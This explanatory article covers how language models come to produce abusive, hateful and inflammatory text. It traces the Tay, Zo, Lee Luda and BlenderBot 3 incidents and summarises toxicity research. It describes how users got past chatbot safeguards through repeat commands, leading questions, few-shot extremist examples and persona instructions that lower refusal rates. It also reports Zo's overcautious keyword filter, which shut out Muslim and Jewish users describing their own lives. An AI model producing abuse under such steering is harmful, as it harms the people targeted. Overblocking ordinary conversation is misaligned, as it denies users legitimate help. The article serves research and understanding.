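# Automated generation of abusive and inflammatory text by language models

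## What counts as automated abuse, and how does a language model come to write it?

Automated abuse is hostile text that a computer program writes. Today the program is usually a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same ability that lets these models draft letters, summaries and computer code also lets them produce insults, threats, hate speech and divisive political posts. Whether a model will write abuse depends on how its developer trained it and on the instructions it receives.

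Researchers have no settled vocabulary for this subject and often use "toxic", "offensive", "hateful" and "abusive" interchangeably. In *Guardians and Offenders*, a survey of work on harmful output from language models, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort the material into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias. They warn that a single message can fall into several of these categories.

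### Four overlapping terms

"Abusive text" is the broadest term, covering text that insults, demeans, threatens or harasses a person or group. If a member of a village football club writes "The committee is a bunch of lazy clowns" on its message board, the post is mildly abusive. It names no individual, and it attacks the committee for its work rather than for its members' origins or beliefs.

Harassment is repeated or targeted abuse of a particular person. If a club member writes to the treasurer every morning, "Still no resignation, Maria? Everyone is laughing at you," the messages are harassment, although any one of them might pass for a bad joke. Whether a text is harassment depends partly on who receives it and how often, which a reader cannot always tell from a single sentence. Zhang and colleagues use the word more broadly to include verbal aggression against groups, but the narrower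 sense keeps harassment separate from hate speech.

Hate speech is text that attacks or demeans people for who they are. This definition draws on the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, which includes attacks based on religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or any other "identity factor", such as disability or sexual orientation. An example about a fictional country is "Don't let Ruritanians join. They can't be trusted with money." The definition is broader than the incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence that international human rights law prohibits. It is not a legal definition, and that law has no universal definition of hate speech.

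The United Nations definition also excludes communication about states, their symbols and public officials, and about religious leaders and tenets of faith. Calling a minister a fool is therefore abusive but not hate speech. Read literally, the exclusion would also cover an ethnic insult aimed at a minister, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the definition. It is probably more sensible to read it as protecting criticism of the office.

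Inflammatory text is text written to provoke anger or set groups against each other, with or without insults. It can be polite: "I bear our Ruritanian neighbours no ill will. I only ask why their pitch has new floodlights while our children train in the dark." A moderator would find no objectionable word in that post, but it may still do more to divide the village than the remark about clowns. It may also be an honest question about the budget. The wording alone can't settle this, because whether text is inflammatory depends on what the writer is trying to do.

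Swearing can make harmless text look abusive. "That was a bloody brilliant save" is profane but hurts nobody. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the United Nations definition of hate speech in *HATEBENCH*, a test of software that detects it. The texts they class as not hateful include some that praise a group of people and use a swear word for emphasis.

These distinctions matter for measurement because much of the research relies on a toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely readers are to find a text rude or hateful. The best-known scores come from Perspective, a free service for comment moderators. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and lists separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and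 attacks on identity. It lists no score for inflammatory text, but the documentation of the *perspective package*, software for using the service, describes an experimental score for comments meant to provoke or inflame. The polite post about floodlights may fit that description, but it doesn't fit the definition of toxicity well. A hate speech detector is narrower still, since it only labels text as hateful or not.

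### How a model writes

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model takes in the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. A program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply.

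In one example, a model continues the words "so long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program randomly picks "all", the next word is "the" with a probability of 0.77. The probability of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and the probability of a whole paragraph is calculated the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely token. Because the picks are random, the same request can produce different replies.

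A model uses this same procedure to write an insult or a recipe, depending on which tokens the context makes probable. The context includes the user's words and everything the model has written so far, so opening a reply with a sneer makes further sneering more likely.

### Training, instructions and refusals

The probabilities come from training, which developers do in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in billions of tokens of text, most of it from the web, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error. Web text contains a lot of abuse. Developers filter some of it out with toxicity classifiers, but these also discard harmless writing, and Jurafsky and Martin list better filtering as an open problem.

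This stage produces a base model, a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text but not yet to act as an assistant. It does not reliably follow instructions. When researchers asked an early OpenAI model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with a similar request about gravity. Likewise, a base model given the first half of a furious comment thread will tend to produce more furious comments without being instructed to, because they are a likely continuation.

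Later stages turn the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train it on many thousands of requests paired with suitable responses, some of which decline an illegal or immoral request. In preference alignment, they show it two replies to the same request, one marked as better, and adjust the model to make the better reply more probable and the worse one less probable. In one of the textbook's pairs, a parent asks the model to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, who is home alone. The preferred reply declines and suggests a babysitter, while the rejected one cheerfully agrees. A further stage rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, and has little to do with abuse.

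Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked is called a refusal, and the model generates it token by token, like any other reply. Safety training shifts probabilities but does not require the model to lose what it learned about how people insult one another. Developers rely on that knowledge when they use language models to flag abuse. Shen and colleagues label refusals separately from "hate" and "non-hate" because a model that declines has not written the requested text.

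Instructions then steer the trained model. The company or person operating a chatbot usually gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before anything the user writes. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. A system prompt or a user's message may include a persona instruction, which tells the model to write as a particular character or kind of person. The same model will write differently if told "you are a patient tutor" than if told "you are a sarcastic football fan."

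OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's published rules for how its models should behave, including which instructions take precedence when they conflict. A few hard limits apply to everyone, but developers who build on the model, or its users, can override the defaults. For example, a user can override the rule against abuse by asking for a "roast", a string of jokes at the user's own expense, which the model should generally provide. This exception is easiest to defend when the person who asks is also the target, because a user who requests the same jokes about a colleague cannot consent on the colleague's behalf. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, presents the rules as covering every reason for which the company intends its models to refuse. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the rules.

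The model is also only one component of what people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Such a system may also contain a filter that blocks harmful requests or replies, so when a chatbot doesn't produce an insult that a user requested, the filter may have blocked it without the model refusing. Such filters offer little protection with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. Retraining can also weaken the model's refusals.

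### Three routes to abusive output

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Maria is a waste of a chair." This could have happened in three ways. A user may have asked for an insult about Maria. A user may have provoked or manipulated a normally polite chatbot into writing it, perhaps to embarrass the company that runs the chatbot. Or Maria may have asked for help with a spreadsheet and received the insult unprovoked.

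Existing classifications tend to use two categories. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) separates harms in a model's direct output from deliberate misuse, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions. Both divisions work well for insults that nobody requested, and Jurafsky and Martin also list verbal attacks on users among the harms of language models. The divisions are less helpful for telling a plain request from manipulation, since someone with bad intentions may use either. This distinction matters because a model that complies with a plain request either lacked safety training that covered the case or was allowed to comply by its developer, whereas manipulation succeeds when an existing safeguard fails.

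Researchers deliberately create the second situation when they test a model with bypassed safeguards, meaning they have induced it to ignore its safety training. The resulting text shows what the model can write, but is poor evidence of what an ordinary user would get by asking. Outside the laboratory, the best-known early case of provocation is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users led into offensive posts in 2016. Users have since drawn abusive posts from Grok, a far more capable chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

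Some cases are hard to classify. If an operator's system prompt calls for a rude persona and the chatbot insults a customer who wanted a recipe, the operator has in effect asked for the abuse, even though the customer has not. A user who sets up a bad-tempered character and then complains about its insults has asked for at least some of them. Classifying such cases requires the system prompt and the whole conversation, and a screenshot of the offending reply rarely includes either.

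### The text and the campaign

All three routes produce text. A campaign is coordinated abuse that also needs accounts, targets and a way to deliver the text. Shen and colleagues similarly describe a hate campaign as a coordinated attack in which someone deliberately targets a person or an identity group to cause emotional harm.

To turn the village quarrel into a campaign against Maria, somebody would have to choose her and find out where she reads her messages. They would need enough accounts that blocking one made no difference, and would have to keep those accounts open while the platform's moderators tried to close them. They would also have to send the messages at times and in numbers that she could not ignore. A language model can write five hundred differently worded messages, but by itself it can do none of the rest. How much it adds depends on which of these tasks was hard without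 it. Anonymous abuse was already cheap to produce and share online, as the United Nations points out, so the wording may never have been the main difficulty in a small campaign against one person. Wording matters more in a large campaign that has to look like the work of many separate people.

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search, post and act over many steps. It still works by predicting tokens, but some of the tokens are commands that other software carries out, and the results return to the model as new text. An agent with access to social media accounts could therefore search for targets and deliver some of the abuse, as well as write it. Someone must connect the model to those accounts or to tools that can open new ones, and the platform must fail to shut the accounts down.

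## How were earlier chatbots made to say offensive things?

Between 2016 and 2022, users got abusive text from several public chatbots that developers had built for friendly conversation, unlike GPT-4chan, whose maker deliberately trained it on posts from an abusive message board. The best-known cases are Microsoft's Tay and Zo, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda and Meta's BlenderBot 3. Sometimes users dictated the offensive words, and sometimes the chatbot produced them in answer to a question.

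### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in "conversational understanding". The chatbot had the persona of a flippant 19-year-old and replied to people on Twitter and two messaging services. Microsoft built it from anonymised public data and, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, from material by professional comedians. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its replies to each user. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

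If a user told Microsoft's chatbot Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever came next. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) traced many of Tay's nastiest tweets to this kind of copying. Echoing users was an old way to keep a conversation going, and Fortune compared Tay with SmarterChild, a chatbot from the turn of the century that did the same. Users had to write the insults themselves, but Tay gave them Microsoft's name and an audience of more than 50,000 followers.

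Some of these users were organised. On his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), the researcher Russell Thomas traced discussion of the repeat function to 4chan, an anonymous message board, where the first thread about Tay appeared on launch day. A retrospective in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures, describes a 4chan post that urged people to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language.

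Tay also wrote offensive tweets that users had not dictated. In an otherwise ordinary exchange, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay's reply linked him to Hitler. When another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay denied it. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes how a journalist teased Tay for failing to choose between two pop singers and received a sexually violent remark about one of them.

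The tweets that Tay composed itself expressed no consistent view. Within 15 hours it had posted both insults to feminism and declarations of love for it, and its replies about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, ranged from praise to mockery. Microsoft was deleting the worst tweets while reporters searched the timeline, so it is uncertain what proportion of the offensive tweets Tay copied rather than composed.

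Microsoft's explanation changed over the first few days. It first attributed the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning and to how some people were talking to it. It then blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". A Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database quotes a third version, in which a group of people had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". "Vulnerability" could equally describe the repeat function or a system that absorbed hostile messages and reused them. Microsoft promised not to bring Tay back until it could better anticipate malicious intent.

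Outside analysts disagree about whether users retrained Tay. According to PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, which hostile users skewed. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a blog post that draws on Thomas's work, argues that nobody retrained Tay. It attributes the repeat function to a hand-written rule left over from ALICE, an open-source chatbot library, and argues that Microsoft's testers should have removed it. Thomas was working from the outside and could say only that Tay used ALICE "or similar" software. Microsoft later declined to tell BuzzFeed News how Tay worked, calling the technology "part of the special sauce".

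The leftover rule explains the copied tweets well, since copying on command requires no learning, but it does not explain the tweets Tay composed. Those may have come from users' messages or from hostile material that Microsoft's filtering missed in the original data. Telling these apart would have required asking Tay the same questions before and after the hostile messages arrived. The story that Twitter users taught a chatbot to be racist in a day may therefore be partly true, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* made a similar point at the time, calling it unclear how much Tay had "learned".

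### Zo and the cost of avoiding subjects

Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*). The analyst Azeem Azhar, whom MIT Technology Review cited, thought Microsoft should also have made Tay refuse messages containing certain words, or answer them with a stock line. Microsoft did roughly this with Zo, a chatbot with a teenage persona that it released in December 2016.

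The Quartz article *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes its writer's conversations with the chatbot Zo, on and off for more than a year, until July 2018. When she wrote that she sometimes got bullied, Zo replied with sympathy and asked what had happened, but when she wrote that she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in discussing religion. Zo was similarly dismissive when she mentioned a bar mitzvah, but gave a friendly answer when she mentioned church on Sunday. If she persisted with a blocked subject, Zo ended the conversation.

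Zo's filter reacted to particular words regardless of context. Such a filter is easy to build and stops some abuse, but it mainly harms people who need the blocked words to describe their own lives. A Muslim teenager could not tell Zo about being bullied, while a bully could presumably keep chatting by avoiding the listed words. Microsoft defended its "checks and balances" as protection against exploitation. After Quartz asked about them, Zo began trying to change the subject when users mentioned Jews or Arabs, but it still eventually left the conversation.

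Zo's filter also missed some offensive replies. In 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Zo about healthcare, and the chatbot's fourth message included a hostile generalisation about the Quran. Microsoft called such replies rare and had seen no coordinated campaign to provoke them. Zo had learned its conversational style from public conversations and some private chats, so the remark may have come from its training data. A filter that checks only the user's message for forbidden topics would not have caught it, because the question was about healthcare.

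Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, restricted what its bots could learn rather than which subjects they could discuss. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that the bots could remember details within one conversation, but that a human supervisor had to approve anything they retained for all users. She said 4chan users had organised several failed attempts to corrupt the company's best-known bot. Kunze had a commercial interest in making these claims, but the safeguard is a sensible response to the kind of attack that PromptRiskDB describes. It would not address hostility already present in the training data.

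### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks. Over 80 percent of them were teenagers, according to The Korea Times (2021).

The chatbot Lee Luda took its style from private messages between couples on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. The Korea Times puts the number at about 100 billion messages, while PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started ‘really hating’ lesbians* (2021) gives 10 billion conversations. Developers can use such data to build a program that composes new sentences or one that picks a suitable reply from stored messages. If the program picks stored replies, an abusive answer may be something a real person once typed to a partner, and the developer could in principle find and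 delete it. A program that composes sentences can produce an insult that appears nowhere in its data.

Users could get hateful text from Lee Luda without a repeat function. Some simply asked for its opinion of a group of people, and it answered with disgust or hatred. Screenshots they shared showed it targeting lesbians, transgender people, Black people and people with disabilities, among others. Other users sexually harassed the chatbot. A Korea Herald report in the AI Incident Database describes it as having been "taught hate speech", which blames its users, as the popular account of Tay does. But hateful answers to direct questions are at least as consistent with prejudice in the couples' messages, since people may well write things to a partner that they would never post in public.

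Scatter Lab's chief executive at first predicted that the chatbot, Lee Luda, would "socialize in time", but the company suspended it in January 2021, less than a month after the launch. Vice's *AI Chatbot Shut Down After Learning to Talk Like a Racist Asshole* (2021) reports that Scatter Lab apologised for the hateful remarks and for a "lack of communication" about how it had used customers' messages. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) reports that the South Korean government opened an inquiry into the personal data. The company was later fined over this data, which included the private chats that had made Lee Luda sound natural.

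### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. It is the best documented of these chatbots, because Meta published its design, code and figures on users' complaints. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe it as a language model with 175 billion parameters that handled each message in several steps. It first determined whether to search the internet and whether to consult its stored notes about the conversation. It then wrote any search query or retrieved any note it needed, added the results to the text so far, and generated a reply.

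Before BlenderBot 3 showed a reply, its software checked both the reply and the user's message with a separate classifier and a list of keywords. If either text looked unsafe, the software discarded the reply and changed the subject. BlenderBot 3 could not change its general behaviour in the middle of a conversation, as Tay is popularly believed to have done, because Meta retrained it only in large batches.

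Bloomberg News (2022) reported that within days the chatbot had repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Meta cleans up new chatbot* describes remarks about Jewish wealth and control of the economy. Meta's terms of use forbade people from deliberately provoking offensive statements, but provocation does not seem to have been necessary. The Media Leader's *Meta’s new AI chatbot spouts offensive speech* (2022) reproduces a post by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, who noted that his example came from "a fresh browser and a brand new conversation". The example therefore did not follow a long build-up, though it could still have been a response to a leading question. Some of the antisemitic remarks contained no insult or swear word, which may be how they passed the filter.

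Meta AI (2022) defended the experiment by reporting that users had flagged 0.11 percent of 260,000 messages, or nearly 300, as inappropriate. The figure came from the quarter of participants who gave feedback, and users who succeeded in provoking the chatbot had little reason to flag its replies. The figure is therefore better evidence about ordinary conversations than about what a determined user could make the chatbot say.

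Shuster and colleagues tested how the underlying model responded to deliberate provocation in a laboratory setting. They switched off the separate safety checks and measured how often at least one of three automatic tools flagged the model's replies. The rate was 1.1 percent after harmless messages and 27.8 percent after unsafe messages that people had written to trip up a chatbot. The public version relied on the separate safety checks to catch such replies.

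The users were also ruder than the chatbot. Paid reviewers read a sample of conversations with a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 and judged 31 percent of the users' messages to be bad. They rated 42 percent of those bad messages, or about 13 percent of all the users' messages, as rude or inappropriate. They put none of the chatbot's bad messages in that category.

This was a problem for Meta's plan to improve the chatbot by training it on its conversations. In a companion study summarised by Shuster and colleagues, ordinary training gave an error rate of 4 percent when all the users were helpful, but 31 percent when half were trolls, meaning people who supplied toxic messages or false feedback. Judging each message separately helped somewhat, but considering a user's whole record worked better because trolls tend to reoffend. The best method cut the error rate to 12 percent.

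Meta kept the demonstration running and applied this approach to its successor, BlenderBot 3x. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained the new chatbot on conversations with the public, filtering out people who had tried to trick it. People preferred it to BlenderBot 3, and it gave safer responses in difficult conversations. A chatbot can therefore learn from the public without becoming abusive if the developer selects what it learns from.

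### Three kinds of harmful reply

A year before BlenderBot 3, *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) proposed classifying such failures into three effects, according to what the chatbot contributes to the harm.

In the "instigator" or "Tay" effect, the chatbot itself produces harmful text. Whether a text is harmful can depend on the audience. One example is a chatbot that read out a newspaper article reporting that Santa Claus was dead, which would be harmful only if a child were listening.

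In the "yea-sayer" effect, the chatbot responds badly to a harmful message from the user, typically by agreeing. Dinan and colleagues also call this the "ELIZA" effect, after a 1960s chatbot that reused users' own phrases in its replies. "I agree with you!" is harmless by itself but not as an answer to a hateful statement. In one test, a user told Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Zo agreed. Scoring the reply alone for toxicity could easily miss this, because the offence comes from the two messages together.

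The "impostor" effect is unsafe advice in a situation where somebody could get hurt. A person taking a strong opioid for back pain asked the voice assistant Siri how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concluded that it was safe to drink until then. The exchange was not abusive, but the mistake could have killed them.

The categories are useful because they call for different remedies. Cleaner training data and better modelling choices can reduce the instigator effect, but the other two require a system to recognise what is happening in the conversation. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on filtered data produced less offensive text but still responded inappropriately when users abused it. Such abuse is common, with estimates ranging from 5 to 30 percent of user messages. In one study, changing the subject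 discouraged users from repeating their abuse, but it can also look like tacit approval. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) adopted the three categories in arguing that tests of chatbots should cover their social effects as well as their conversational quality.

The instigator effect is named after Tay, but the name is an awkward fit. When Tay repeated a slogan on command, the user had instigated the harm. The tweets Tay composed itself fit the category much better. Lee Luda's hateful answers to questions about minorities also fit, unless the user had already expressed contempt for the group, which would make them closer to yea-saying. The scheme classifies replies by what they do in a conversation, not by why the system produced them, so it cannot be used to determine whether users or developers were more to blame.

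### What the systems had in common

The developers of these chatbots could filter the training data, block a subject or replace a finished reply, but they had no reliable way to steer the wording of a reply. Meta's launch announcement described a method called Director, in which a classifier helps to choose each word as the model writes. According to Shuster and colleagues, the version that Meta released did not yet use it. Users also had little control over wording. Someone who wanted abuse about a particular target could dictate it to Tay, or ask leading questions that might not produce it.

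Earlier chatbots had some memory, but it was short. Tay stored conversations, and BlenderBot 3 kept brief notes for later use, such as the colour of a user's cat, though remembering a fact like that is much easier than following an argument over twenty messages. The larger versions of BlenderBot 3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words, including any notes and search results. Their choice of whether to search was based only on the user's latest message.

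The output often made little sense in context. Quartz found Tay's inoffensive tweets funny but confusing, and often irrelevant to the conversation. Thorbecke (2022), in *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, recounts that BlenderBot 3 told a CNN reporter that it was human and had a wife, and that Trump was still president. The chatbot's users flagged messages as nonsensical about twelve times as often as inappropriate. Lee Luda is a partial exception, because its hateful replies did answer users' questions. However, the replies that PinkNews and The Next Web quote are only a few words long, and expressing disgust that briefly takes very little coherence.

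## How does a language model produce abuse when asked?

Users can ask a modern language model for an insult with a specific target, tone and length, which they could not do with early chatbots. If the model complies, the text will usually fit the request. Models learn this ability from their training text, which contains many kinds of abuse. A request, a few examples or a persona instruction makes abusive output more likely. Safety training makes it less likely, but studies of models' internal workings suggest that much of the ability remains.

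### Abuse in the training text

The best-documented case is GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its training text was about eight million web documents linked from the discussion site Reddit. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored these documents with Perspective. About 4.3 percent of them, or roughly 340,000, had a toxicity score of at least 0.5, even though OpenAI had left out links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. The figure was 2.1 percent in an independent recreation of the collection. At least 63,000 of the documents found in both collections had also appeared in communities that Reddit banned or restricted.

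These rates are close to an earlier estimate, cited by Gehman and colleagues, that 0.1 to 3 percent of online content is abusive or toxic. Books contain abuse too. GPT-1, an older model that OpenAI trained on English books, produced more toxic text than GPT-2 when given no prompt (text for the model to continue).

Even training text meant to suit children may contain abuse. BabyLM is a recurring competition to train small models on no more than 100 million words. Its call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), reports that models trained on the competition's own text collection wrote hate speech. A later analysis found racist and sexualised passages in the collection, and a higher share of toxic sentences than in the training text of some larger models. The organisers have now issued a cleaned version.

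### How context changes the odds

The model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The software converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "Maria's report was" and has only two options, the civil "thorough", with a logit of 4, and the insulting "pathetic", with a logit of 1. The probability of the insult is:

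e¹ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 2.72 / (54.60 + 2.72) ≈ 0.047, or about 5 percent.

Now suppose the same sentence follows a request for a nasty review of Maria's work, and that this context adds 4 to the logit of "pathetic", making it 5. The probability becomes:

e⁵ / (e⁴ + e⁵) = 148.41 / (54.60 + 148.41) ≈ 0.731, or about 73 percent.

The model's parameters have not changed. The odds between the two continuations depend only on the gap between their logits, and each point added to the insult's logit multiplies the odds in its favour by e. Four points multiply them by about 55, so a short request can turn a rare continuation into the usual one. Temperature also changes the gap, because the software divides every logit by the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the original gap of 3 shrinks to 1.5, and the probability of the insult rises from 5 to 18 percent without any hostile context.

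Even a rare insult becomes likely over many attempts. At the original rate of 4.7 percent per sample, the probability that 25 independent samples contain no insult is 0.953²⁵, or about 0.30, so the probability of at least one is about 70 percent. This affects how to interpret studies that count a prompt as a failure if any one of 25 samples is toxic.

A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and most insults take several, so the software repeats the calculation at each step.

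### Hostile and harmless prompts

Gehman and colleagues measured the effect of context. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Five models each wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, and Perspective scored the results. The models were GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL, one of which imitated Wikipedia.

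When GPT-3 generated 25 continuations for each prompt, at least one was toxic for 87 percent of the toxic prompts and 50 percent of the non-toxic ones. If every non-toxic prompt had carried the same risk, a rate of less than 3 percent per continuation would have produced the 50 percent figure. The true average was probably somewhat higher, since prompts differ. Some innocent-looking prompts were especially risky because they ended with an opening quotation mark or halfway through a common phrase that often ends in a swear word.

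The Wikipedia setting of CTRL was the least toxic when it wrote without a prompt, but it produced toxic text for 82 percent of toxic prompts, not far below GPT-3's rate. An encyclopedic style therefore gave little protection against toxic prompts.

The researchers also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Its toxicity rate on toxic prompts was 88 percent. Raising the logits of harmless words, the reverse of the adjustment in the example about Maria, reduced the rate to 80 percent. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs reduced it only to 81 percent, presumably because many insults contain neither. Further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 59 percent, while further training on toxic text raised it to 96 percent.

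These results come from models dating from 2018 to 2020, which had no safety training. The scores also agreed less well with the researchers' own judgements on machine-written text (a correlation of 0.65) than on human-written text (0.83). *TriEval* (2026) adds that Perspective can change between versions, which makes old scores hard to reproduce. Scores for single continuations also don't capture harassment, which the 372 studies surveyed by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explored less than slurs, stereotypes and profanity.

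*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models, comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, instruction tuning reduced the toxicity rate from 20.33 to 2.58 percent on non-toxic prompts and from 98.75 to 62.79 percent on toxic prompts. Proportionally, the reduction was much smaller on toxic prompts.

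It is unclear exactly what these percentages measure. The paper describes them as average toxicity scores, but some are higher than the average maximum scores it reports for the same outputs, which an average cannot be. They are more likely the share of prompts that led to toxic text. The comparison between versions should still hold, since the same procedure produced both figures. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) also reports toxic continuations of non-toxic prompts, and argues that developers cannot protect a model just by screening what users type.

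### Examples in place of retraining

Giving a model half a sentence to continue is a crude way to control what it writes. GPT-3 made finer control much easier because it could pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) tested this ability on extremist text. McGuffie and Newhouse's research centre, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had previously trained GPT-2 on a large set of mass shooters' manifestos for 10 to 12 hours, after which the model wrote everything in the style of a manifesto. With GPT-3, a few sample posts or paragraphs replaced the retraining, and a user could switch ideology or format by changing the samples.

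In one test, researchers asked GPT-3 questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. Without examples in the prompt, its answers were neutral and mostly accurate, and they included the fact that QAnon had posted antisemitic comments. When the researchers placed a few answers written from a believer's point of view before the same questions, GPT-3 produced answers from that point of view, including a denial that QAnon was antisemitic. The facts it had learned about the movement made the imitation more detailed.

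The mechanism is the same as in the example about Maria, but here it applies to a whole outlook. Each biased answer in the prompt made similar answers more probable, even to questions that the examples did not cover. GPT-3 also invented forum threads with several participants and produced hateful comments in Russian from English descriptions, but with more grammatical errors than in English.

McGuffie and Newhouse showed that GPT-3 could produce such text, but they gave no success rates and did not test whether readers found it convincing. They took their published samples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, which limits cherry-picking. They did not report checking whether GPT-3 had copied passages from its training data. They considered OpenAI's precautions strong and worried more about similar models without them. The comparison with GPT-2 is the most durable part of the study,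 because the finding that a few pasted examples could replace hours of training does not depend on judging the quality of the text.

### Persona instructions

A persona instruction needs no examples of abuse. Naming a person may be enough if the model has learned how that kind of person writes. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues tested this in *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), using the version of GPT-3.5 available to developers in March 2023. They gave the model 90 personas through its system prompt, including politicians, dictators, athletes, ordinary names and simple descriptions such as "a good person". The model then wrote about more than 120 targets, such as countries, religions and professions, and completed 2,000 of the RealToxicityPrompts sentences. The researchers collected over 500,000 outputs.

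In most of the tests about targets, the researchers asked for something negative. With no persona, the model's average toxicity score was 0.11, and its probability of complying with a request for toxic text was 0.13. As "a bad person", it scored 0.62 and complied with a probability of 0.96. As "a good person", it scored 0.06. The persona therefore affected both the tone and the willingness to answer. The averages use the highest score among the five outputs for each persona and target, so they describe the model's worst output rather than its typical one.

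Asking for something toxic about a target, rather than something good, raised the average score across personas from 0.13 to 0.32, but it also reduced the probability of an answer from 0.99 to 0.55. Models can easily learn to refuse explicit requests for abuse during safety training, because developers collect similar requests as training examples. A persona can imply the same request without stating it.

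When ChatGPT wrote as real people, toxicity averaged 0.40 for dictators and 0.15 for businesspeople. Deshpande and colleagues asked an earlier OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad", and its answers correlated strongly (0.7) with the toxicity of the text ChatGPT wrote as that persona. This suggests that the hostility came more from a person's reputation in the training data than from how that person actually spoke. Toxicity also varied by target, from 0.10 for African people to 0.29 for Northern Europeans. Northern Europeans usually receive less abuse online, so the training data alone does not explain this difference. The researchers suspected bias in the human feedback used for safety training.

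The numbers apply to a model from early 2023 that developers have since replaced, but the effect has persisted. In *PersonaHate* (2026), persona instructions lowered the refusal rate for hateful requests in all three commercial models tested, by 12 to 67 percentage points depending on the model.

### What safety training changes inside a model

Safety training makes abusive text less likely. Suppose it reduces the insult's logit in the example about Maria from 1 to −3. The probability falls from about 5 percent to less than 0.1 percent, but a context that adds 4 to the logit would bring it back to 5 percent. Real training may work this way, or it may remove the ability to produce the insult altogether, depending on what it changes inside the model.

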